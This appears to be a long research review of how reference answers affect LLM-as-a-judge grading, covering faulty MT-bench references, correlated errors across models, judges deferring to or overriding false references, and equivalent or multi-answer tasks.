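Wrong solutions can easily end up in a widely used benchmark, as happened with GPT-4's reference answers for MT-bench. Inflection AI reported that many of these were incorrect, and Krumdick and colleagues later corrected 15 of the 40 answers to mathematics and reasoning questions before running their own test.

One of the faulty references concerns the area of a triangle with vertices at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4's reference uses the correct formula, which gives

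area = ½ × |0 × (1 − 3) + (−1) × (3 − 0) + 3 × (0 − 1)| = ½ × |0 − 3 − 3| = 3

But GPT-4 wrote the middle term as +3. The terms then cancelled to give an area of 0, so GPT-4 concluded that the three points lie on a line. A judge that uses this solution as its reference will reject the correct answer, 3, and accept an answer with the same sign error.

MT-bench gives the judge references by default for these two categories, so anyone who used the published references repeated the same mistakes for every model they tested. Testing more models wouldn't average those mistakes out. On the triangle question, a model that answers 3 gets no more credit than one that answers 5, so the benchmark fails to reward the better model.

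If every faulty reference had a wrong final answer, GPT-4's *p* on these questions would be 25/40, or 0.625. The true value is probably somewhat higher, because some references reached the right final answer through invalid reasoning. A 2026 model would presumably make far fewer mistakes on MT-bench, but evaluators now use harder questions, on which its solutions may again be unreliable.

### Why judges favour their own wrong answers

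The matching model also predicts that a self-generated reference will make a judge lenient towards its own answers. If a model makes a mistake as a candidate, it may well make the same one when it solves the problem as a judge, so *q* could be close to 1 for its own answers. The judge should also reject fewer of its own correct answers, because a model that solved a problem once is likely to solve it again.

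*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) provides some evidence that a model solving a problem again will often repeat the same wrong answer. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in 89% of its samples on average, but that answer was correct in only 48% of cases.

Krumdick and colleagues found that, as expected, judges in single grading were more lenient toward their own wrong answers. This bias appeared with every kind of reference, but it was particularly large with no reference or with the judge's own solution. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that self-generated references make the bias worse than giving no reference at all. If the judge and the candidate make the same mistake, the judge can't discover it by comparing their answers.

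They also warn that model-written, human-checked references might increase this bias. The matching model gives less reason to expect that, because a correct reference contains no mistake for the judge to share. A judge might still prefer answers written in its own style, but the comparison of self-generated references combined right and wrong solutions, so it can't show whether this happens.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

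Using a different model as the judge avoids having a model grade itself, but it helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions: HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions.

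For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues took the questions that both had answered wrongly and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. This is almost exactly what *q* measures. On HELM, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong option on more than 99% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models.

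More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues' regression implies that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong on a HELM question, they would choose the same wrong option about 60% of the time. If both were one standard deviation more accurate, this would rise to about 74%. A stronger judge is still better overall because it makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes it makes are more likely to match those of other strong models.

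Newer models showed the same pattern in a small study. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When both GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 67% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 50% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rates expected by chance were 27% to 38%, allowing for each model's preference for certain option letters. Each comparison is based on only 12 to 15 questions, and the result for Claude Opus 4.7 wasn't statistically significant.

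*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which the paper attributes to shared misconceptions and attractive wrong options. This figure may not be directly comparable with those for pairs of models. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, a question that only one model got wrong would automatically count as 100%.

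Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the answer keys. Ding notes that a minority of the GPQA questions appear ambiguous or mislabeled, and on one of them all four models chose D while the key gives B. Strong models are the most likely to agree on the right answer, so faulty keys would make them in particular appear to share mistakes. This could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared errors.

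### Shared mistakes in free-form mathematics

A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a free-form mathematics problem can have any number, so one would expect *q* to be lower in mathematics. Liu tested this with four models from different developers (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) and counted the questions on which all four gave the same wrong answer.

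| Benchmark | Type of question | Majority answer wrong (%) | All four gave the same wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad mathematics | 26.6 | 4.0 |
| GPQA | Graduate science, four options | 63.1 | 3.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Many subjects, up to ten options | 54.2 | 14.3 |

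The AIME results are the clearest evidence that models tend to give different wrong answers in mathematics. The panel's majority answer was often wrong, but the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer. The sample is small, with 30 problems in each year's set. But on OlympiadBench the panel was unanimously wrong on 4.0% of the problems, slightly more than on GPQA. Liu describes shared errors as near zero on competition mathematics, which is true for MATH-500 and AIME but not for OlympiadBench.

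The GPQA and MMLU-Pro results are hard to interpret. The panel's majority answer was right on only 37% of the GPQA questions, while the much smaller reasoning judges in Sun and colleagues' study solved about 71%. The panel's models may have run out of space before answering, or the program may have failed to find the answers in their output. Either problem would lower both the panel's accuracy and the number of unanimous mistakes, so the 3.0% rate of unanimous mistakes may be too low. Liu attributes the higher rate on MMLU-Pro to its ten-option format, but more options should make chance agreement less likely than on GPQA.

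Liu also read the GPQA questions on which the panel was unanimously wrong. The models had typically applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving a thermochemical quantity in the default textbook unit. A judge solving the problem alone would probably make the same kind of mistake.

If *q* is close to zero in mathematics, the errors of a judge with a wrong solution will be mostly false negatives. In the simple model, the weak judge's false positive rate would fall from 36% to zero and its accuracy would rise from 49.6% to 64%, but it would still reject 60% of correct answers.

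A low *q* also depends on the judge solving the problem without seeing the candidates' answers. If the judge solves it in the same prompt that contains those answers, it may copy a candidate's mistake, which can raise *q* even in mathematics. GPT-4 apparently did this on the inequality from MT-bench. If the judge solves the problem in a separate prompt, the only mistakes it shares with a candidate are those both models would make on their own.

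### How shared mistakes distort benchmark scores

Kim and colleagues also tested the matching rule in its pure form, using a judge's own answers as the answer key for other models. On HELM, the judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

In an invented example, a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and uses its answers to grade a weaker and a stronger model. When the judge and one of these models both get a question wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time.

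| Number of questions | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Only the candidate right | 5 | 15 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| **True score** | **60** | **90** |
| **Score from the judge** | **64** | **78** |

The weaker model gains nine points from mistakes it shares with the judge and loses five on questions that it answered correctly but the judge didn't. The stronger model gains three and loses 15, because the judge can't recognize correct answers to questions it got wrong. The gap between the two models shrinks from 30 points to 14.

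Judges that assess answers by reading them are biased in favour of stronger models. Comparing answers with the judge's own solution can have the opposite effect, lowering the score of any model that is better than the judge. The two effects might cancel out in some benchmarks, but an evaluator can't count on it. Kim and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to measure the errors separately for each pair of judge and candidate.

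### Does a judge from another company make different mistakes?

Choosing a judge from another company helps somewhat. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from the same company chose the same wrong option more often than other pairs did, by about 2 percentage points on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared architecture added another 8 points. These differences are small compared with how far the average pair's rate of choosing the same wrong option exceeds chance.

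Liu found a similar pattern in whether models fail on the same questions. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated attempts by one model, 0.52 for different models from the same family and 0.47 for models from different families. Switching to another model in the same family therefore lowered the correlation more than going from there to a different family.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a better way to find models that fail differently. They compared 38 models on ten benchmarks and counted how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. They then subtracted the agreement expected by chance, accounting for wrong answers that most models choose. An evaluator estimating *q* should still count agreement on these popular wrong answers, because a judge that chooses one will accept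 it from a candidate whatever the reason they agree.

Tieman and Markou measured how similar two models are by compressing their responses to 100 open-ended prompts, such as requests for jokes or titles. Texts with common patterns take up less space when compressed together. After they corrected for how often each character appears, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167, where 0 is chance). When they compared the meaning of the responses instead, similar and dissimilar pairs had almost the same excess agreement.

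An evaluator could use this method to choose a judge without answer keys. But even the least similar pairs shared more mistakes than expected by chance, and the overall relationship was modest, with an average rank correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning. Tieman and Markou haven't tested whether choosing dissimilar models improves grading.

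## What happens when the supplied reference is wrong or the judge disbelieves it?

A reference answer can lead a judge into two opposite failures. The judge may follow a wrong reference and reject correct answers. Or it may override a reference that its prompt tells it to follow, because the reference conflicts with its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. Researchers have produced both failures by deliberately altering reference answers. Judges usually follow a wrong reference if it is plausible, even on questions they can answer themselves. When the reference is absurd, many override it, although the strongest judge tested rarely does.

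### Deliberately wrong references

Krumdick and colleagues had people edit the human-written references for their finance and MT-bench questions, keeping each reference's style but adding a mistake that changed the final answer. The prompt still told the five judges that the reference "is always correct". The test covered only questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly.

The table shows the judges' kappa with the human graders, who worked from the proper references. The last two columns separate the questions each judge answered correctly from those it got wrong.

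| Reference in the prompt | All questions | Judge's own answer correct | Judge's own answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Borrowed from another question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

A wrong reference lowered the judges' overall kappa to 0.21, from 0.46 with no reference. Kappa fell only on questions the judges could answer themselves, from 0.56 to 0.22. On the questions they couldn't answer, it was already low without a reference.

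Most of the new errors were correct answers marked wrong. An edited reference conflicts with every correct answer, but it seldom changes the verdict on a wrong one, because a wrong answer rarely contains the mistake the edit introduced.

A judge that always followed the reference would have rejected nearly every answer, for a kappa of about 0. The judges scored higher because they still accepted some correct answers. Krumdick and colleagues read these verdicts and found that most were right only by mistake. For example, a judge wrote that the answer agreed with the reference when it didn't.

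In a few cases, though, GPT-4o detected that the reference was wrong and did not follow it. One question was about the difference between annuities and individual retirement accounts, and the edited reference had swapped their definitions. GPT-4o wrote that the reference contained "significant inaccuracies" and marked the candidate's correct answer as correct.

Only GPT-4o did this. The choice of questions may be part of the reason, because GPT-4o was the one judge certain to have answered all of them correctly.

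An overall kappa can be higher than the kappa of each part, so the 0.50 in the row for borrowed references isn't necessarily a misprint. Suppose there are two equal-sized groups of answers, and a judge accepts 90% at random in a group where 90% are correct, and 10% at random in a group where 10% are correct. Its kappa is 0 in each group. Across both groups, it agrees with the humans on 82% of answers when chance would give 50%, so its kappa is 0.64. The overall kappa is higher because the judge accepts more answers to the easier questions, even though it can't tell good answers from bad ones within either group.

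Phi 4's overall kappa probably rose for the same reason when it graded with its own solutions. The 0.50 may therefore be right, but it doesn't show that a borrowed reference helps. In both groups, kappa was lower with a borrowed reference than with none, although the margins of error (0.08 to 0.10) are about as large as the differences.

### False solutions in physics marking

*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer judges: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1. The judges marked answers to 1,151 physics questions from university textbooks and from GCSE and A-level papers, which British pupils take at about 16 and 18. Most questions were worth one or two marks. Three people at Durham University also marked every answer, and their majority verdict served as the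 standard.

Each judge marked the answers under three conditions. In blind marking, it saw only the question and the answer. In the second condition it also had the official solution, and in the third it had a false one. DeepSeek-V3.2 made the false solutions by changing each official solution in one of five ways, such as flipping a sign, doubling the main number or moving it by a factor of ten. With either kind of solution, the judge had instructions to mark strictly by comparison but to credit an alternative method if it was clearly correct. The judges returned a mark with no written analysis.

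Yeadon and colleagues measured a judge's error as the difference between its mark and the human mark, divided by the marks available. A judge that gives one mark out of two to a fully correct answer has an error of 0.5 on that question. Individual human markers had an average error of 0.051 against the human majority mark. The committee in the last row is the average of the five judges' marks. The final column is calculated from the other three.

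| Judge | Blind | Official solution | False solution | Break-even share of false solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.131 | 0.083 | 0.381 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.065 | 0.249 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.216 | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.185 | 0.112 | 0.369 | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.112 | 0.101 | 0.384 | 4% |
| Committee | 0.127 | 0.083 | 0.316 | 19% |

The official solution helped every judge, but it helped least the judges that were already accurate without it. Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 had the lowest errors when marking blind and improved by only 0.022 and 0.011. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest blind error and improved by 0.073.

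The gain also came entirely from flawed answers. On the 652 answers that the human markers gave full marks, the committee's error was 0.079 without the official solution and 0.084 with it. On the other 499, the committee's error must therefore have fallen from about 0.19 without the solution to about 0.08 with it.

One of these questions asked for the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. The answer left out atmospheric pressure and gave about 4.2 million newtons instead of 28 million. All five judges gave it full marks when they marked blind. Across all the answers, the five blind judges unanimously gave full marks to 13 that the human markers had given zero. When the judges had the official solution, that number fell to two. The number of fully correct answers that every judge gave zero rose slightly, from nine to 12.

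False solutions raised the error much more than official ones lowered it. For the committee, the official solution reduced the error by 0.044, and the false one raised it by 0.189. The last column of the table shows the percentage of false solutions in a reference set above which a judge would mark more accurately without a solution. It is 19% for the committee and only 4% for Grok 4.1.

These limits assume that real mistakes in a reference set do as much damage as the artificial ones, which may not be true. They are still useful for comparison with the original MT-bench references, 37.5% of which were faulty.

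On the 652 fully correct answers, the judges' errors were between about 0.04 and 0.12, both in blind marking and with official solutions. With false solutions, the errors rose to between 0.29 and 0.60, so the judges withheld 29% to 60% of the marks. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that judges defer to the solution instead of evaluating the physics themselves.

The judge deferred only partly, however, because a completely obedient judge would have withheld nearly all the marks on most of these questions. The actual judge may have given some marks for correct working on longer questions and others because it recognized the right answer. Without written analyses, there is no way to tell which marks were given for which reason.

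False solutions did less damage to the judges' ranking of the answers. The rank correlation with the human marks, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relationship, was 0.72 to 0.85 in blind marking and 0.59 to 0.74 with false solutions. Yeadon and colleagues describe the ranking as intact, which is too strong for a judge like GPT-5.2, whose correlation fell from 0.80 to 0.64.

The ranking is also of limited use for comparing models. Each question had only one answer, so the correlation shows whether a judge ranks answers to different questions sensibly, not whether it would score a correct answer above a wrong one on the same question. If both answers differ from a false solution, the judge may give both zero.

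The answers came from GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, which probably makes blind marking look better than it would on current answers. Judges catch weak models' mistakes more easily, so an official solution might help more with answers from a 2026 model. The questions were also fairly easy. On 771 Durham University exam questions, for which the judges had no official solutions, their blind errors were 0.20 to 0.25.

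### References the judge doesn't believe

*Judging Against the Reference* studies the opposite failure, in which a judge overrides the reference. The paper takes factual questions with short answers and replaces each reference answer with a wrong one. GPT-4o then writes one candidate answer to match the original reference and another to match the replacement.

One question asks for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. The original reference is Shere Khan, the tiger, and the swapped reference is Bing Russell, an American actor. With two references and two candidates, there are four pairings:

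| Reference in the prompt | Candidate answer | Verdict that the test counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |

The test then compares the judge's accuracy on the first two pairings with its accuracy on the last two:

gap = accuracy with original references − accuracy with swapped references

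A judge that follows every reference has a gap of 0. A judge that ignores the reference and always grades by the truth gets the first two pairings right and the last two wrong, so its gap is 100 percentage points.

The paper tests 13 judges on four sets of questions. In a random swap, like the one with Bing Russell, the new reference is an answer of the same type from another question. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 wrote a wrong answer that could pass for a right one, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" when the question asks what makes up Iceland. The researchers kept only swaps whose new reference conflicted with the judges' beliefs.

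Random swaps on SciQ, a set of science exam questions, caused some of the largest drops. The last two columns show how often each judge accepted each of the two candidate answers when the prompt contained the swapped reference. A judge that always followed the reference would accept every answer that matched it and none of the true answers.

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference (%) | Accuracy, swapped reference (%) | Accepts the matching false answer (%) | Accepts the true answer (%) |
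|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 | 49.8 | 14.0 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6 | 49.3 | 14.7 | 16.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 92.7 | 35.1 | 47.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3 | 58.3 | 92.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0 | 85.2 | 94.4 | 25.4 |
| GPT-5 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 98.8 | 8.2 |

The paper attributes the drops to judges relying on their own knowledge instead of the reference. This explanation fits Qwen-2.5-72B fairly well, since the model accepted the true answer 77% of the time even though the reference contradicted that answer.

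GPT-4o instead rejected about 86% of both kinds of answer, which put its accuracy at 49.8%, about the same as guessing. It seems to have required an answer to be true and also to match the reference, and no answer could do both when the reference was false. The small Qwen-3-4B with thinking accepted most answers that met either condition.

Plausible swaps had a much smaller effect. On SciQ, the gap fell from 48.7 points to 22.0 for GPT-4o and from 59.8 to 13.2 for Llama 3.3 70B. On the other three sets, the Llama and Qwen judges each lost less than 6 points with plausible swaps.

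This helps explain why the physics judges followed false solutions. A number that is wrong by a factor of two looks like an ordinary answer, but a judge can tell that something is wrong when the reference for a question about *The Jungle Book* is an actor's name. Most real mistakes in reference sets are presumably plausible, so the random swaps overstate how often a judge would override a reference in practice.

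The strength of the judge's belief also seems to matter. On FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, the gap was small when the facts changed quickly and larger when they were stable. Judges also overrode the reference more often when the swapped name belonged to a famous person. The paper suggests that judges know more about famous people and so have more reason to disbelieve the reference.

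### Does any disagreement lead to overriding?

To check whether the judges' beliefs caused the gap, the researchers also tested references that matched those beliefs. They asked each judge the question directly and, where its answer differed from the original reference, used that answer as the swapped reference. The gap almost disappeared on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into Google.

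According to the paper, this is evidence that judges can follow instructions and compare answers reliably when the reference doesn't contradict what they learned in training. This makes it unlikely that GPT-4o failed the other tests because it couldn't match a name or follow the output format.

But the result also suggests that disagreement alone isn't enough to make the judge override a reference. The judge disagreed with the original reference in these cases, so if any disagreement made it override, its accuracy should have been much lower with that reference than with its own answer. The gap between the two accuracies was near zero, so the judge apparently followed original references that it disagreed with.

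This is probably because the disagreements were mild. In the paper's example, the question asks for a word meaning the separation of church and state. The reference is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". In such a case, a judge can easily accept that another answer might be right, and it probably wasn't very confident in its own.

### Do stronger judges obey more?

*Judging Against the Reference* reports that greater capacity doesn't fix the problem, and calls it a fundamental limitation of current judges. Its results support this for parameter count in models that don't reason at length. On SciQ with random swaps, the gap grew from 42 points for Qwen-2.5-7B to 49 for the 32B version and 58 for the 72B version.

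The claim is too broad for the reasoning models. GPT-5's largest drop on any set, with either kind of swap, was 2.8 points. Thinking also reduced Qwen-3-30B's gap on SciQ from 49.3 points to 13.8, but it reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's gap only from 44.3 to 40.0. With thinking, the larger model therefore followed the supplied reference far more reliably than the smaller one.

GPT-5 wrote the plausible swaps itself, which could have affected its results on them, but it did nearly as well on the random swaps. The comparisons show that at least one judge from 2025 had almost overcome the problem, but they don't establish that reasoning was the cause, because the models also differ in their training.

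An evaluator who uses a 2026 model probably has more reason to worry about a judge that follows a wrong reference. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after GPT-5, had a marking error nearly three times as large when it was given false physics solutions as references as when it marked without any.

### Can a prompt make the judge follow the reference?

The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The first told it to base its verdict only on the reference. The second added worked examples with swapped references. The third had it write out its reasoning before the verdict, and the fourth repeated that process several times and took the majority verdict. The table shows the gap in percentage points on SciQ and on PopQA, a set of mostly "who" factual questions.

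| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reasoning first | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning first, majority verdict | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

Only the direct instruction reduced the gap on all four question sets with both kinds of swap, but most of the gap remained. Examples made little difference or widened the gap.

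Written reasoning reduced the gap for plausible swaps on every set and almost removed it on PopQA, but with random swaps it widened the gap on three of the four sets, by 17.5 points on SciQ. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o had explicitly overridden the reference. On the Mowgli question, it wrote that the reference was incorrect, that the candidate had repeated the error, and that the answer should have been Shere Khan.

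All of these results come from GPT-4o, one of the judges most prone to overriding. The standard prompt was a template OpenAI published for grading factual questions. With an older published prompt, the gap on SciQ with random swaps rose to 74.3 points. Prompt wording can therefore make overriding much worse, though no wording tested removed it.

Yeadon and colleagues had one judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, write out its reasoning on the physics questions. This reduced its error with false solutions from 0.369 to 0.253 and its blind error from 0.185 to 0.108, so a false solution still more than doubled the error.

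DeepSeek's separate reasoning model did worse. Its error rose from 0.103 when it marked blind to 0.391 with false solutions, the highest in the study. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the model may use its longer reasoning to make a more thorough comparison with the solution, which strengthens its deference. This would fit the high obedience of GPT-5 and of Qwen-3-30B with thinking, though a single model is weak evidence.

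### Obedience and truth

The two groups of experiments score the same behaviour in opposite ways. *Judging Against the Reference* measures whether the judge follows the reference, so a judge that rejects a false answer is marked wrong if that answer matches the reference. Krumdick and colleagues measure whether the judge's verdict is correct, as established by experts with correct references. When GPT-4o overruled the faulty reference on annuities, it was right by their standard, but the swapped-reference test would have marked it wrong.

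With a swapped reference, the test counts every factually wrong verdict as right and every factually right one as wrong. A judge's factual accuracy is therefore 100% minus its reported accuracy. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-5 would fall from 95.3% to 4.7%, and Qwen-2.5-72B would rise from 35.1% to 64.9%. GPT-4o would stay at about 50% because it rejected nearly everything, so overriding the reference didn't help it by either measure.

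For most benchmarks, the judge should follow the reference even when it conflicts with the judge's own answer, because a verified reference is usually more reliable. Some references are also newer than the judge's training data, as when an office or a sporting title has changed hands, and a judge that relies on its training data will reject up-to-date answers. Other benchmarks contain deliberately false premises to test whether a model can reason from them.

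Mistakes are also easier to fix with a judge that always follows the reference, because an evaluator can correct a faulty reference and grade the answers again. If the judge overrides some references, the grading standard varies from question to question and changes whenever the evaluator switches judges.

The case for grading by the truth rather than the reference is strongest when nobody has checked the references and the judge is good at the task. In the Durham study, the judges could mark most correct school physics answers accurately without help, but they lost that accuracy when they followed a false solution. Following a wrong reference does even more harm in training, because correct answers earn nothing and answers that repeat the reference's mistake earn the full reward.

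Sometimes the reference is too narrow rather than wrong. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), a paper on how models handle ambiguous questions, checked 30 verdicts by the judge Gemini-2.5-Flash and found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the reference assumed a less obvious meaning, such as who played the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate answered that the two characters have no names. The judge ignored the reference and accepted this answer. The researchers counted the verdict as an error but found it hard to fault.

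*Judging Against the Reference* proposes training judges on examples where the right verdict requires them to set aside their own beliefs. If this worked, the judges would be more likely to follow correct references they disbelieved, but also more likely to reject correct answers when the reference was wrong.

An evaluator can avoid part of this conflict by asking for the grade and any objection to the reference separately. Krumdick and colleagues told their human graders to follow the reference but report any errors in a separate note. A model judge could do the same, and a person could then check the references it questioned. The grades would stay consistent, and the judge's knowledge would help correct the references. None of these studies tried this with a model, so it is unclear how many faulty references a judge would report, or how many good ones it would question.

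## Why can a correct reference still lead to a wrong grade?

A judge can accept a correct reference and follow it, yet still give the wrong grade. It may not recognize that an answer means the same as the reference. It may give credit for a correct result reached by invalid steps. On a task with many good answers, it may penalize one for differing from the reference. Incidental details, such as a score printed next to the reference, may also affect its grade.

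### Equivalent answers

One of Yeadon and colleagues' physics questions asks which is longer, a 100.0-metre soccer field or a 100.0-yard American football field, and by how many yards. The textbook's answer is 9.4 yards. GPT-3.5 answered 9.361 yards, which is the same length before rounding. The human markers gave it the mark, but all five judges gave it zero when marking without the official solution.

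Judges still make errors of this kind when they have the solution. In the unanimous verdicts described earlier, the solution removed most of the undeserved full marks but didn't reduce the number of undeserved zeros. Yeadon and colleagues explain that the solution gives a judge the right number, which helps it catch a wrong one, but "9.4 yards" alone doesn't tell it whether 9.361 yards is close enough. They suggest that the solution may even act as a stricter template, but the number of undeserved zeros rose by only three, which is too few to establish this.

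The judges also rejected reasonable estimates and sound explanations in unfamiliar wording. One question asks roughly how many books fit in a library with 3,500 square metres of floor space. The official answer is 600,000, with no range given for acceptable estimates.

An evaluator can put the missing rule in the prompt. In their solar-cell study, Han and colleagues gave the judges the permitted margin of error along with the computed answer. Such rules are easy to write for numbers but much harder for explanations. Letting the judge write out its comparison probably also helps. The physics judges had to return only a mark, which left them no space to convert a unit or rearrange an expression.

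### Right answers from invalid reasoning

Suppose a candidate simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, and a judge that compares it with a reference of 1/4 will accept it. The same method turns 36/64 into 3/4, but the correct value is 9/16.

Using that verdict as a training reward would reinforce a method that usually fails. Even a reference that includes worked steps prevents this only if the judge reads the candidate's steps instead of stopping when the final answers match.

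The problem grows with the length of the answer. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 81 practice cases for the German state law examination. Candidates must write a complete legal opinion that identifies each legal issue, states the requirements of the relevant rule, applies them to the facts and draws a conclusion. They repeat these steps for every sub-issue, so an opinion can reach the correct final conclusion even if its analysis is missing or faulty at many points. The judges therefore compare the whole opinion with a reference solution, and these solutions average 7,080 words.

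One of the physics questions looks like a measured example of this failure. A host pushes a cork 2 cm wide into a jug of wine, and the question, as Yeadon and colleagues paraphrase it, asks for the force on the cork. The official answer is 5,760 newtons. GPT-3.5 got about 5,882, and all five judges gave it the mark even though they had the solution. The human markers gave it zero. According to the paper, GPT-3.5 had calculated the force on the whole base of the jug.

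The two figures differ by only 2%, so a judge that allowed for rounding could accept the answer without following the derivation. But 5,760 newtons is the weight of nearly 600 kilograms, an implausible load for a cork. The official figure may itself be the force on the base, in which case the human markers made the mistake, not the judges.

### Tasks with several acceptable answers

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on tasks with one acceptable answer and tasks with many. The judge voted three times on each item. The paper reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items the judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone. A judge that flags items at random scores 0.5.

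The single-answer test used 500 pairs from HaluEval, a dataset that gives each question one correct and one invented answer, along with the background knowledge needed to tell them apart. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the knowledge nor a reference answer, 0.852 with the knowledge, and 0.919 with the reference. Two repeat runs with the reference gave nearly the same result.

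Part of this gain is the mechanical advantage mentioned earlier, since the judge can pass a correct answer just by matching it to the reference. The judge wrongly flagged 4.4% of correct answers with the reference, compared with about 15% with the background knowledge. It caught 88.2% of invented answers with the reference and 85.0% with the knowledge, which the paper considers the fairer comparison. By these figures, about three-quarters of the reference's advantage over the knowledge comes from correct answers.

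The judge flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it saw the answer alone. The paper suggests that the question prompted the judge to recall an answer of its own and grade against it. This explanation is uncertain because the two prompts also differed in wording, but it is consistent with other cases where a judge's own wrong solution made its grading worse.

For a task with many acceptable answers, the paper used FRANK, a dataset of news summaries in which people labelled each sentence as factually correct or not. Each article also has a human-written reference summary. The judge looked for errors in 310 summaries containing 320 faulty and 312 correct sentences.

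| Material given to the judge with the summary | Faulty sentences flagged (%) | Correct sentences flagged (%) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93 | 80 | 0.565 |
| Article | 84 | 31 | 0.769 |
| Reference summary | 95 | 85 | 0.552 |
| Article and reference summary | 93 | 70 | 0.618 |

Giving the judge only the reference summary worked no better than giving it nothing. When the judge had the article, adding the reference raised the share of correct sentences it flagged from 31% to 70%.

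Suppose an article about a flood reports that three people died and a school closed. The reference summary mentions the deaths, and the candidate mentions the school. Both are accurate, but a judge that checks the candidate against the reference finds no support for the school closure and reports an error. Checking the candidate against the article would have prevented this mistake. The paper suggests that the judge relied on the reference even when it also had the article because comparing two short texts is easier than finding the relevant passage in a long one. This is an interpretation, since the experiment measured only the verdicts.

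The result held up in two repeat runs, but it comes from one judge and one dataset. The scoring also relied on a small language model to decide whether a complaint referred to a particular sentence. A second model counted fewer complaints as matches, but the drop was similar with and without the article.

The correct answer can also depend on which documents the candidate was given. In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) created 3,395 multiple-choice questions about Korean fire-safety law, each of which requires two linked documents. One question asks how to measure floor area when checking the size of a floor's openings. The fire-safety decree refers to the building rules, which measure from the centerlines of the walls. A model given both documents should choose that definition, but a model given only the decree should answer that it can't tell.

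GPT-4o recognized the missing information on 72% of the questions, and four open models did so on 43% to 54%. If an evaluator used the centerline definition as the reference in both conditions, a judge would reject an answer that pointed out the missing information and accept one that the model had guessed or remembered.

### Guidance for physics essays

Essays are a more extreme case, because markers may not even agree on which of two is better. Yeadon and colleagues had the same five models mark 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Five people had also marked every script out of 100. The models marked once without help, once with the human markers' guidance, and once with that guidance plus five marked example scripts. The guidance listed course content and ideas an essay might include.

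| Condition | Rank correlation with human marks | Average error (marks) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.088 | 13.4 |
| Guidance | −0.044 | 12.9 |
| Guidance and scored examples | 0.034 | 3.2 |

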